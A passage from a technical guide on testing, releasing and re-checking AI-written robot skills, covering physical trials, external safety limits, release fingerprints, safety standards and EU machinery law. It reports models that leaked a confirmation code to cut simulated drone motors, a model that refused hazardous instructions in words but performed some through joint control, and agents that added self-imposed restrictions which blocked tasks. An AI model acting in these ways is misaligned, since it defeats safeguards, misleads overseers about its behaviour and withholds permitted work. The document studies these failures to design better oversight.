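| Dummy mug | Plastic mug weighted to 350 g; 0.1 to 0.4 m/s | 18 ordinary, 6 with planned faults | Ordinary runs meet the contract; fault runs abort as it specifies |
| Real mugs | Four kinds of ceramic mug, behind the fence | 20 | No run breaks the contract |
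| Normal conditions | A working kitchen without the fence, operator present | 40 | No run breaks the contract, and the operator never has to step in |

The dry run shows whether the software has the shelf's position right, which the team needs to know before putting a real shelf in the arm's path. The foam block then shows how quickly the arm reacts to contact. If an arm moving at 0.1 m/s presses with 9 N before it stops, the team should find out why before increasing the speed.

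The tester might create the planned faults by covering the camera, blocking the shelf, or pulling the mug out of the gripper during the lift. One run should test the emergency stop while the gripper holds the plastic dummy mug. Some grippers release their grip when the power is cut, and the team should find this out before using a real mug. The team should take down the fence only if its risk assessment allows people near the arm.

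Any breach of the contract sends the skill back, and so does a tripped limit, even if the mug lands in the right place. An operator's intervention counts as a failure unless the recording shows that the skill was behaving correctly. What happens next depends on the cause:

- If the skill's code is wrong, the corrected version goes through review and simulation again and restarts at the dry run.
- If the simulator is wrong, for example because the real arm sags by 5 mm, the team corrects it and repeats the simulated tests. The skill can resume at the stage it had reached if it passes unchanged.
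- If the test set-up is at fault, such as an unplugged camera, the team repeats the run but keeps the original in the record.

The set-up fault category is tempting because it lets a favoured skill continue. The team should agree beforehand what counts as a set-up fault, and someone other than the skill's author should apply the rule.

Physical failures can also be informative. Li and colleagues report that after the endoscope controller failed all 16 insertions, a coding agent used physical results labelled by people to improve the policy over four generations. Successful insertions rose from 2 of 21 attempts to 17 of 21.

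### Twenty runs without a failure

Twenty clean runs with real mugs would be good evidence against a defect that causes frequent drops. A skill that drops one mug in ten has an 88% chance of dropping at least one in twenty runs, but for a skill that drops one in a hundred, the chance is only 18%.

By the same bound as for the simulated runs, the success rate could still be as low as 86%. The bound is weaker for any single condition. If only six of the twenty runs used the highest shelf, the success rate there could be as low as 61%. The runs also give no direct evidence about wet or glass mugs if the team tested neither.

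The 40 runs in a working kitchen raise the lower bound for those conditions to about 93%. That might be enough for a supervised robot, but not for one that works alone. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that acts correctly 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements.

The 299 runs without a failure needed to show 99% success would take about ten hours at two minutes each, including the time to put the mug back. That seems reasonable for a skill that many robots will use. Automatic resets make this testing easier. Li and colleagues cite a study that ran about 850 physical episodes in 24 hours with three human interventions.

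Trials cannot rule out rare, serious harm. Showing that a skill injures someone in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs would take about 300,000 runs without an injury, or more than a year of continuous running. Nobody should run those trials with people within the robot's reach, so protection has to come from other measures.

### Limits outside the skill's code

A robot can enforce limits in software or hardware that the skill cannot change. A team still needs these limits after review and simulation because they work the same way whether a skill has a hidden defect or the planner calls a sound skill at the wrong moment. A person has to press an emergency stop, while a protective stop triggers automatically, for instance when a scanner detects someone near the arm.

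| Limit | Illustrative setting | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.4 m/s at the gripper | A slow arm trapping a hand against the shelf |
| Force | 20 N | The first instant of an impact, before the arm reacts |
| Workspace | The box in the contract | A collision inside the box, or a carried object sticking out of it |
| Geofence, for a mobile robot | The kitchen floor | Entry to the wrong room if the robot has mistaken its position |
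| Protective stop | A person within 50 cm | Harm caused by stopping, such as a dropped mug |

None of these limits covers the purpose of the movement. An arm could put a mug of hot coffee on a shelf above a child while staying within every limit. The contract's precondition that the mug be empty is meant to prevent this, but it works only if something checks the mug.

#### DroneServer's geofence trials

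DroneServer checks every command on its own server before passing it to the drone. In one test, Ramos Silva and Burke asked language models to fly a simulated drone to a point 50 km north, far outside the permitted zone. Eleven model configurations each received the order five times with each of two autopilots, for a total of 110 trials. According to Li and colleagues, the model declined the command in 48 trials and the server blocked it in the other 62, so no drone left the zone.

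All 110 drones stayed safe, but only 62 trials tested the geofence. If every model had declined the order, the drones would have stayed safe even with a broken geofence, so Ramos Silva and Burke also report a stricter score that counts only attempts the server blocked. The 62 attempts provide less evidence than 62 different tests would, because they repeat one order against one fixed rule. They don't test a route between two permitted points that cuts across the boundary.

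The team also ran 29 tests of hostile or mistaken commands, and the server behaved as specified in all of them. Ramos Silva and Burke stress that they wrote both the server and the tests, and that all of this evidence comes from simulation.

The model's refusals are a poor substitute for such limits. Li and colleagues describe a test of OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-6 Astra on a small physical arm. When asked beforehand whether it would carry out 15 hazardous instructions, the model declined them all. When it controlled the arm's joints, it refused none and completed the harmful act in 4 of the 15 trials.

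#### How limits fail

DroneServer requires a confirmation code before dangerous commands such as cutting the motors. The server sends the code to whoever issued the command, which stops accidental calls. However, some models given a malicious prompt returned the code and cut the simulated drone's motors. Only the limits on altitude, speed and position held in every trial. A confirmation request for place_mug should therefore go to a person through a separate channel, not back to the planner.

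A limit can also contain a bug. The documentation of DroneServer's control library gives the battery level as a fraction from 0 to 1, but one autopilot reported 77% as 77.0. A low-battery action set to trigger at 0.25 would never have triggered. Ramos Silva and Burke corrected the conversion. Confusion over reference heights had also, at various times, turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground. Bugs like these are a good reason to start the trial plan by deliberately triggering each limit.

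Stopping isn't always the safest response. When DroneServer loses reliable position data, it still accepts commands to land, hold position or return, but rejects commands to take off or start a new mission. Similarly, place_mug might let the arm hold the mug or lower it slowly but block any new grasp.

Limits that trip too often cause problems. Li and colleagues simulated monitors that interrupt a robot when they predict failure. Even with perfect, instant detection, more than about 2–3% false alarms led to enough unnecessary resets to lower task success overall. The study measured task success, so a team may well accept more false alarms to protect people. But if the arm stops every few minutes for no reason, someone will eventually turn the limit off.

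Some newer systems also try to judge an action's consequences. LEASH (Li et al.) uses a separate model to review the task, each proposed action and each gripper opening. On 92 simulated tasks, it cut the rate of harm from 11.2% to zero for GPT-6 Astra and from 61.2% to 12.7% for the related GPT-6 Luna. A check like this might flag the hot coffee, but the Luna result suggests that it will miss some hazards, so it should supplement fixed limits on speed and force rather than replace them.

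### Releasing one exact version

Trials provide evidence about the version that ran, so if someone edits a constant afterwards, the robot has an untested skill. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prevents this in a physics laboratory, where a language model writes programs to control lasers and trapped ions.

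Every command to the equipment needs an authorization token that is valid only for that command's exact contents. When the model writes a script, the system first searches the code for forbidden operations. It then runs the script in a simulator and checks every operation against the limits set for each device. A script that passes gets a single-use token. Sensitive operations need a token from a human operator instead.

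The system also stores a fingerprint, or hash, of each approved script, so a script can run again without another simulation only if it is unchanged. Wang and colleagues attacked the system with 1,932 test scripts and about 250 tests of its internal functions. No approval carried over to a modified script, and all 631 ordinary calibration scripts passed.

They also describe weaknesses that a robot team could easily copy:

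- If an operator tightens a device's limits, approvals issued under the old limits remain valid until someone revokes them.
- A routine scan of the code folder can run a file written by the model before any check. Approval only works if there is no other route to the hardware.
- The simulator follows one path through each script. Its simulated light detector always reports zero, so code that runs only after a higher reading goes untested.

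Wang and colleagues partly avoid the last problem by rejecting scripts in which the next step visibly depends on a measurement. A robot skill such as place_mug can't follow that rule because it has to react to a missed grasp, so its tests must include both successful and missed grasps.

For the first problem, a robot team could compute one fingerprint from everything that affects the skill's behaviour:

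release = hash(code, weights, default parameters, primitives, configuration, limits).

Tightening the force limit would then void the approval automatically. Because their operators adjust limits often, Wang and colleagues chose not to repeat every simulation after each change. A household robot's limits should change much less often, so repeating the tests would be easier to justify. The fingerprint must include the weights of any learned policy and the default parameters, which some systems, such as OpenGo, adjust after validation.

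The release decision should also be separate from the system that wrote the skill. In a study of industrial commissioning cited by Li and colleagues, a small language model committed to invented plans on 21 of 22 tasks that had no answer. An external acceptance layer rejected all 21. For place_mug, a named person should make the decision and may release the skill under tighter limits than the contract sets. If the arm performed well at 0.25 m/s but twice came close to the force limit at 0.4 m/s, the team could release the skill with a lower maximum speed, which would then have to become one of the external limits.

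### What the safety standards require

Technical standards set their strictest software rules for the parts of a machine that protect people. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, has two parts. The first covers the robot, and the second covers the application, which is the robot together with its gripper, the objects it handles and its surroundings. A new skill mainly affects the application, since the same arm is more dangerous carrying a knife than a mug.

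ISO 13849 grades safety functions in machine control systems, such as a protective stop, by performance level from a to e. At level d, a common requirement for robots, a function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this at 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years on one robot. The standard therefore relies on calculations based on the system's design and the failure rates of its components.

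Those calculations cover random hardware failures and are of little use for software, which fails because of design mistakes. For safety software, ISO 13849 requires a controlled process that runs from a written specification through design and coding to testing and validation. IEC 61508, a more general standard for electronic safety systems, uses four safety integrity levels. From the second level up, it highly recommends both static analysis and dynamic testing, and a developer who omits a highly recommended technique must justify omitting it.

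These software rules would normally apply to the program that enforces the 20 N limit, not to place_mug. But if the team relied on place_mug's own code to keep the force safe for people, that code would become safety software too. A practical reason to put the limits outside the skill is that the team then has to develop only one small program to the stricter standard, instead of every skill in the library.

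The table gives a rough guide to what each kind of evidence can support.

| Claim | Review or analysis | Simulation | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety software follows its specification | Necessary | Useful for cases that are hard to create | Necessary on the real controller |
| The arm can reach every shelf height | Useful | Good evidence if the arm model is accurate | A few positions as a check |
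| The arm stops in time | Supports the estimate | Supports the estimate | Necessary, with the heaviest load |
| Contact forces are safe for people | Identifies likely contacts | Helps choose the worst cases | Necessary if the design relies on limiting force |
| The emergency stop works | Checks the wiring and logic | Not enough | Necessary |

ISO 10218 and ISO 13849 are written mainly for industrial machinery, while ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, which are closer to a machine that puts away mugs at home.

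Humanoids fit these standards less well. An arm usually stops where it is when it loses power, but a humanoid falls over, perhaps onto the person the stop is meant to protect. In 2025 ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. Until a dedicated standard exists, developers have to work out in the risk assessment how a humanoid can reach a safe position, and then test their solution on the hardware.

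### The EU Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets legal safety requirements for machinery sold or put into use in the European Union. It will apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive, as a Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms. In January 2026, several industry groups signed CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026). A team that depends on those provisions should check whether their date has changed.

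The EU amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026. The main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will now be part of that regulation instead of applying through the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment does this by moving the regulation to a different section of the AI Act's annex.

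The amending act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also clarifies which AI systems perform a safety function under the AI Act. The system's intended purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system doesn't qualify merely because it automates a task, adds convenience, or is part of a regulated machine. On this reading, a learned policy that grasps mugs has no safety function, but a learned detector that stops the arm when a child approaches does.

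#### When new software makes someone the manufacturer

Under the Machinery Regulation, new software can count as a substantial modification, which means the robot needs a fresh assessment. The definition covers both digital and physical changes made after the machine has gone on the market or into use, provided the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned them. The change must also create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. That change in risk must require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

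Some summaries leave out the final condition, which concerns guards or stability. Nemko Digital's *EU Machinery Regulation*, for example, describes only an unforeseen change that affects compliance, such as by adding a hazard. The official definition includes that condition, so it covers fewer software changes. The examples below are interpretations, not legal rulings.

| New skill | Probably a substantial modification? |
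|---|---|
| place_mug, on a robot whose maker planned for such skills and whose limits already cover it | No |
| An outside developer's knife-handling skill, which the maker did not foresee and which needs a new guard and changes to the safety controls | Yes |
| An unforeseen lifting skill that could tip a mobile robot unless someone adds a stabilizer | Yes |
| An update that only lowers the arm's speed | No |

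Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations, as Taylor Wessing's *New rules for machinery products* (2023) notes. Nemko Digital says these include a full conformity assessment and a new CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU requirements. If a robot's maker describes in advance which kinds of skill the robot may run and within what limits, an owner who installs such a skill from an app store is less likely to become the robot's legal manufacturer.

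The regulation excludes machinery built specially for research and for temporary use in laboratories, so it doesn't cover many of the experiments in this field. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment. It isn't obvious whether a home robot with an arm counts as such an appliance, so its maker should get legal advice before relying on the exclusion.

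#### Evidence for conformity

The manufacturer has to assess the risks and show that the machine meets the essential safety requirements, because passing review and simulation doesn't by itself establish that it conforms. A machine that follows harmonised standards, which the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet those requirements. Where harmonised standards don't yet exist, Taylor Wessing (2026), writing before the July amendment, says manufacturers should base the risk assessment on current technical standards and the state of science and technology.

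The assessment procedure depends on the machine. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists annexes for internal production control, type-examination, full quality assurance and verification of individual units. Under internal production control, the manufacturer carries out the assessment. Under the regulation as adopted in 2023, an independent body must assess safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning. A learned child detector could fall into that group, but place_mug on its own probably would not.

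### The release record

An assessor who has never seen the robot should be able to tell from the record what the team released, why, and on what evidence. The entries below are illustrative.

| Entry | Content for place_mug |
|---|---|
| Identity | Release fingerprint, the version of each part, and the robot, gripper and camera models |
| Intended use | Empty ceramic mugs up to 350 g, shelf heights of 0.8 to 1.4 m, adults nearby |
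| Risk assessment | Each hazard, such as a trapped hand, with the measure that reduces it and the remaining risk |
| Contract | The version in force during the tests, with reasons for its thresholds |
| Code review | Who or what reviewed each file, the faults found, and the answers to open questions |
| Simulation | Simulator version, seeds, physical settings, judge and all results |
| Physical trials | All 99 runs from the dry run onwards, with logs, video and any interventions |
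| External limits | Settings, test results and measured stopping distances |
| Known gaps | No glass mugs, no wet handles, no trials with children nearby |
| Decision | Who approved the release, when, and under what conditions |

The physical trials entry has to include discarded runs. Ramos Silva and Burke account for all 1,070 trials in their main count. They scored 1,037, declared 23 void and excluded 10 because their own equipment had invalidated the result. If a place_mug record listed only 20 successes, an assessor couldn't tell whether the team had run the skill 20 times or 35.

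The record should also include changes to the criteria. Ramos Silva and Burke changed four scoring or test settings after some of the flights, and every change made passing easier. For example, they first required a drone to arrive within 15 m of its target, although the software gave the model a limit of 20 m. Raising the requirement to 20 m turned three failures into passes. The change was reasonable, and they published both results, so readers can see that it made little difference.

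The record should draw on data that the skill can't alter. DroneServer judged flights from position data and server logs, never from the model's own account. The server adds each decision to a log that it never overwrites, but someone with access to the file could edit it later without leaving a trace in the log. Storing a signed copy elsewhere would help reveal such edits.

The law sets some minimum record-keeping requirements for safety software. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published* says machines will have to store data each time software with a safety function makes a decision. As adopted in 2023, the regulation requires machines to keep that data for one year and a log of uploaded safety software versions for five years. These rules may not apply to place_mug itself, but they would apply to the software that limits its force. It makes sense to keep the skill's record for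 at least as long, because an investigator who finds that the force limit tripped will want to know which version of place_mug was running.

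## Re-checking skills as the library and the robot change

The release record covers one version of place_mug on one robot, but the library and the robot keep changing. place_mug can therefore fail even if nobody edits its code. The skill that runs before it may leave the mug in a state that violates place_mug's preconditions. A new library entry may lead the planner to pick a different skill. Someone may also fit a new gripper, update the firmware, change an interface or knock the camera.

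### A handoff that fails

Suppose a skill called unload_mug takes mugs out of a dishwasher and sets them on a tray, and place_mug then moves them to a shelf. The first version of unload_mug leaves each mug upright. A developer changes it to leave mugs upside down so that water drains out. The new version passes its tests because its success condition requires only that the mug rest on the tray. The contract for place_mug requires an upright mug, so all of its tests start with one, and they pass too.

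When the planner calls one after the other, the arm grips an upside-down handle and sets the mug rim-down on the shelf. The log records a failure of place_mug, so a developer who reads only the log may start repairing the wrong skill.

If place_mug checks its preconditions, it doesn't start, which is safer but leaves the mug on the tray. *CoEvolve* (2026) describes a system that writes programs for humanoid robots and runs a verifier after each phase. The verifier measures task progress, whether the load is supported and stable, the robot's configuration, and its contacts with the surroundings. The next phase starts only if these measurements pass. Otherwise the system revises one part of the plan and tries again from the last accepted state. A physical robot can't always return to that state, for example if the mug has broken.

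### Counting the combinations

To find bad handoffs before release, a team has to test skills in sequence. A library of 50 skills has 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs of different skills. Order matters because unloading a mug before placing one is different from unloading it afterwards. At 25 runs per pair and 45 s per run, the tests would take 61,250 runs and about 32 days of simulated time. There are 117,600 sequences of three different skills. Adding one skill to a library of 50 creates 100 more pairs.

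If each contract also specifies the skill's end state, the team needs 50 sets of runs instead of 2,450. Each set starts one skill from the full range of states its preconditions allow and checks that the skill always reaches that end state. A program can then compare the end states with the preconditions for all 2,450 pairs without running a robot. In the example, the contract for unload_mug specifies "mug on the tray", but place_mug requires "mug upright on the tray", so the program flags the pair.

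The comparison covers only what is in the contracts. If wet handles appear in neither contract, the comparison won't reveal that unload_mug leaves them wet. The team should therefore still run the pairs that the planner calls most often. If 60 pairs account for nearly all the calls in the logs, running each 25 times takes 1,500 runs, which the team can easily manage.

### When a larger library makes a task worse

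A new library entry can interfere with an old skill even if the two never run together. Suppose the library gains store_cup, which is described as "put away a cup or mug" but was tested only with light plastic cups. A planner that used to call place_mug for a ceramic mug may now call store_cup. The closest published evidence is about coding agents that read library entries before they write a program.

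In *ASPIRE*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a library from repairs that agents made during simulated tasks. Each entry describes a kind of failure and when to apply the fix, and some include a code sketch. Entries are checked only once, before they join the library. A fresh verifier agent attempts the original task with the entry on some of the seeds and marks it sound, defective or untested. A coordinator admits the entry only if the verifier reproduced the success and the code uses only permitted functions.

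The team then took snapshots of the library after different numbers of source tasks and had an agent write one program for each of 20 unseen test tasks. The last two columns show two of those tasks, both with altered instructions.

| Source tasks behind the library | Average success, 20 test tasks | Stove and moka pot | Soup and tomato sauce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 0% | 78% |
| 25 | 13.7% | 2% | 68% |
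| 50 | 21.5% | 68% | 2% |
| 90 | 30.5% | 26% | 70% |

Average success rose at every step, but success on the stove task fell from 68% to 26% as the number of source tasks grew from 50 to 90. Over that range, eight of the 20 tasks got worse, seven improved and five stayed the same, although several of those eight fell by only one to three runs in 50.

The new entries may not have caused the fall. The agent wrote a new program at each library size, so a poor program could be bad luck. Luck may also explain the swings on the soup task. Having the agent write several programs with each snapshot would separate the two explanations. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that entries can become stale or misleading because nothing tests them again after admission. The verifier couldn't have caught harm to other tasks, since it tries an entry only on the task it came from.

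Other experiments also suggest that extra entries don't always help. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, gave agents a skill learned on the task at hand, then let them add skills from other tasks. First-attempt success rose for three agents but fell from 67.5% to 52.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of six runs in 40 that could be chance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, tested the same model on 105 cluttered simulated tasks. It succeeded in 46.9% of runs without a library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one written by Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's library was mostly recipes for locating objects and had few checks on the grasp. In the failures the team inspected, the model reused distances and thresholds from earlier tasks and kept adjusting them after they had failed.

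Re-checking can also find improvements. Lu and colleagues reran five low-scoring tasks with a complete library and further debugging. Four improved, including two drawer tasks that went from 0% to 52% and 72%.

### A microwave fix that broke the stove tasks

A test that compares old and new versions can miss regressions if it covers too few tasks. *DynaHarness* (2026) describes a system that revises its skills after failures, then runs the old and revised libraries on the same tasks and seeds. The revision must not lower the total number of successes or increase the number of failures attributed to the system's own software. It also must not reduce successes on any task that the underlying learned policy already handled by itself.

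One revision that passed this paired check extended a motion for putting objects into a microwave to every region that rested on a piece of kitchen equipment. That included the flat hob of a stove, which the software treated as a cavity 5 mm tall, so the robot tried to insert objects into the hob instead of setting them on top. In the next full evaluation, successes on five hob tasks fell from 80 of 100 to 1 of 100. Reverting the revision restored all five tasks.

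The team needed the per-task results to diagnose the problem. The same round included a new skill for closing a hinged door, which raised success on a microwave task from 0% to 25%. If the team had looked only at the round's total, it would have kept or discarded both changes together. The per-task results showed that the door skill helped and the insertion motion did harm. Apart from the microwave task, no other task in the comparison changed by more than one success.

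### When the robot changes

The SEAR study also tested an unchanged program on a changed robot. This was the program mentioned earlier, whose success rate fell from 94.4% to 66.0% under hidden hardware faults. It handled most of the faults well, succeeding 90% of the time under the seven kinds that left the scene camera in place, but it succeeded only 9% of the time when the camera moved.

The program located the object again before each move, which corrected for many errors in the arm. But it used the camera's recorded pose to convert image positions into room coordinates, and nothing checked whether that pose was still right. A learned policy in the same study still succeeded 69% of the time after the camera was moved. So a team that uses both kinds of skill can't assume that a change harmless to one is harmless to the other.

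Practice wore through the gripper pads on the study's physical robots, so extensive hardware testing can gradually change the robot being tested.

For planned changes, a list of what each skill needs can narrow down which skills to re-check. In *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) store each skill with its preconditions, expected effects and required capabilities. Their system compares these with the target robot and edits only the robot-specific code. After a gripper change, such a list would show which skills depend on the old gripper's functions, but not how well the new fingers grip a glazed handle.

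### Mistakes that stay in memory

Agents that learn from their own runs can carry an error into much later ones. In one SEAR experiment, an agent had to build its own success detector, which it calibrated on sixteen runs. Three of those runs failed, and in all three the object happened not to move. The detector then reported success in 699 later runs and was wrong in 91% of them. Because the agent stopped as soon as the detector reported success, 637 runs ended without another attempt at the grasp.

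The agent saved the detector's result in memory as a fact, and every later session inherited it. This run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same setup but without that detector scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Identical setups often gave quite different scores in this study, so the detector may not explain the whole gap.

Skills can also keep precautions that are out of date. Wang and colleagues examined 116 failed or partly successful test runs on physical arms. In 87 of them, the program got no further because of a restriction or a set movement that the agent had introduced. Usually one mishap in practice had prompted it. One agent never reached beyond 0.49 m, although tilting the gripper by 15° would have extended its reach to 0.56 m. A team that re-checks only the skills that cause damage would miss restrictions like this one.

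A change to a verifier needs its own tests. The system described in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) runs a revised verifier on a separate test suite before adopting it, and keeps the cases where the verifier and the benchmark disagreed. For the place_mug skill, those cases might include a mug that looks released but is still touching one of the robot's fingers.

### 57 accepted changes and no success

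A robot may still fail at a task after many accepted improvements to its skills. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes the 123-round attempt at skill discovery mentioned earlier, in which agents had to make a robot in the RoboCasa simulator put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. Fifty-seven changes to the skill library passed the tests, but the robot never completed the task.

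Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If step j of a task succeeds with probability pⱼ once the robot reaches it, the whole task succeeds with probability

S = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ.

If each step of a fifteen-step task succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds 21% of the time. Raising one step to 99% adds only about two points to the total, and adds nothing if another step always fails. In the fridge task, more than half the runs failed at the first step and almost none got past the fourth. Later skills therefore rarely ran, so their tests were unlikely to reveal a difference.

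Some accepted changes also stopped working. A fix for finding the top shelf passed every test in round 36, then failed once the programs and camera viewpoints had changed. The skill had accumulated 33 numerical thresholds that suited particular recorded scenes. It also called another skill to locate objects, and changing a skill like that could silently break the skills that called it. Until late in the project, the replay tests couldn't isolate a fault inside a nested call.

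People also made 113 repairs to the software that judged changes and recorded the results, about two for every accepted change. For a long time, that software recorded some requests for new perception models as failed attempts when they had never been tried, which discouraged the agent from pursuing them. Wang stresses that this was one run with no control group, so it suggests possible causes but doesn't measure their effects.

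### Which changes should trigger a re-check

Li and colleagues call for a physical version of continuous integration, the software practice of rerunning tests after every change. Running every test after every change would be impractical on a robot, so a team has to decide in advance which checks each kind of change requires. The table lists a suggested minimum for each.

| Change | Code review | Simulation | Hardware trials |
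|---|---|---|---|
| A skill's code or weights | Changed code and every skill that calls it | The skill's own tests, then the regression suite | Repeat from the dry run |
| A new skill or description | Overlap with existing descriptions | Whether the planner still picks the right skill; common pairs | The new skill, and any pair that handles objects differently |
| A shared primitive | Every caller | Every caller | The callers with most contact or highest speed |
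| Default parameters | Whether they stay within the contract | The new combination of values | If speed or force goes up |
| Camera position | Code that uses the recorded pose | The new pose | Calibration, then short trials of skills that use the camera |
| Gripper or its pads | Constants that depend on the fingers | New dimensions and friction | Grasp, hold and release tests |
| Firmware or interface | Changed units, names and timing | The new controller with the simulated arm | Stops and limits first, then slow runs |
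| Planner model | Its prompt and permitted calls | Skill choice and whole tasks | A few whole tasks under supervision |
| Judge | Its success condition | Recorded runs, scored again | If verdicts change on runs that supported a release |

A changed release fingerprint can trigger many of these checks automatically. The team also needs a list of what each skill calls, directly or through another skill, to know which other skills to test.

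A file comparison won't reveal worn pads or a camera that has been knocked out of position, so the robot needs a short routine check. Each morning, for example, it could locate a printed marker, touch a fixed post and hold a 350 g weight for five seconds. If the marker appears more than 5 mm from its known position, the robot disables every skill that uses the camera until someone recalibrates the camera. These values are again illustrative.

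### Choosing the regression suite

A regression suite tests whether behaviour that used to work still does. It should cover every situation the change can affect, including many unrelated to the original failure. The microwave revision applied to any region resting on kitchen equipment, so its suite needed to cover the hob, the worktop and the inside of a cabinet as well as the microwave.

Finding such situations takes little effort if the team replays recorded observations. The team runs the old and new code on every stored scene and lists the scenes where the outputs differ. In the DynaHarness case, the list would probably have included the hob.

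*RoboRSI* (2026) used replay to confirm why a bell-tapping skill had stopped without acting. The skill's code had classified the bell as too close to the edge of the image. On a recorded observation, the old code stopped again because a coordinate of 239 exceeded its limit of 237, while the new code completed all 22 recorded calls. Both versions then ran from the same three starting states. The old version succeeded once and the new one three times, which met the requirement, set beforehand, of at least two successes. Replay identified the line of code responsible for the failure, but three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

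Suppose the team changes `camera.find`, which 30 of its 50 skills call. An illustrative suite might contain:

| Part of the suite | Runs |
|---|---|
| 25 runs of each of the 30 callers | 750 |
| 10 runs of each of 60 common pairs | 600 |
| 5 runs of each of the other 20 skills | 100 |
| New layouts, objects and camera views | 200 |
| Total | 1,650 |

At 45 s each, the runs take about 21 hours of simulated time, or roughly one hour on 20 simulators in parallel. The 100 runs of unrelated skills can expose dependencies that nobody listed.

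Wang recommends keeping most of the suite the same between releases so that the team can compare results, but changing the new layouts each time. He also recommends a held-out set like the one for a single skill, and suggests starting some simulated runs just before the changed step so that earlier failures don't prevent the test from reaching it. These recommendations are plausible but untested.

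### Capping the loss on any one task

A rule about average success allows a gain on one task to offset a large loss on another. The team should also limit the loss on each task, but a strict limit combined with few runs will reject harmless changes. Suppose the robot succeeds 80% of the time on each of 50 tasks, and the old and new versions each get 20 independent runs per task. Even if the true success rates have not changed, there is about an 8% chance that the new version will have at least four fewer successes than the old one on a given task, and about a 99% chance that this will happen on at least one of the 50.

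A loss of four successes should therefore lead to a second test instead of an immediate rejection. The team could run the flagged task another 100 times with each version and reject the change if it loses 15 or more successes. Together, the two stages reject a harmless change only about 2% of the time and detect a fall in success rate from 80% to 50% on a single task about four times in five.

Differences between versions need to be confirmed, because some don't recur when the tests are repeated. When Wang's system reran pairs of trials in which the old and new versions had disagreed, nearly half of the differences disappeared. DynaHarness rejected one candidate after a two-point drop over 800 runs, but both versions scored 76.5% in a later matched comparison on the affected tasks.

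The second test applies only when a skill fails where it used to succeed. A single breach of a safety limit still sends the skill back, as in the first hardware trials.

Small permitted losses can also accumulate. If each update is allowed to lower a task's score by two points, ten updates could lower it by twenty. To prevent this, the team should compare each candidate with both the current version and a fixed earlier release.

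### Rolling back and retiring skills

When an update causes harm, the quickest safe response is usually to restore the previous release and look for the cause afterwards. The team has to keep everything the old fingerprint covers, including the primitives and configuration, because old skill code may not work with new primitives. The old release also needs a short re-check if the robot has changed since it was approved, because a version of place_mug approved before the camera moved, for example, is no safer than the new one.

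Restoring files doesn't undo what an agent learned in the meantime. After the false successes in SEAR, deleting the faulty detector would have left its conclusions in the agent's memory. Each library entry should therefore record which evaluator approved it and on which runs. If that evaluator is later found to be wrong, the team can suspend all the entries that relied on it until they pass again. Wang also recommends separating ideas that failed a test from untested ones, and letting conclusions expire when the evaluator changes.

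An approval should also expire, perhaps after six months or 5,000 calls, whichever comes first. A skill should be removed from the library if it fails its re-check, depends on hardware the robot no longer has, or duplicates a better skill. Lack of use is a weaker reason for removal, because a skill for shutting off a leaking tap may be valuable even if nobody has needed it. But unused skills still take time to maintain and can make it harder for the planner to choose the right one. In Wang's final rounds, the robot called none of the eleven models that the research agent had newly registered.

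Retiring a skill also changes the library. Before removing store_cup, the team should list the skills that call it, hide it from the planner in simulation and run the regression suite. If nothing gets worse, the team can remove it from the robot and archive its code, its test record and the reason for its removal, so that nobody later readmits the skill without knowing why it was retired.
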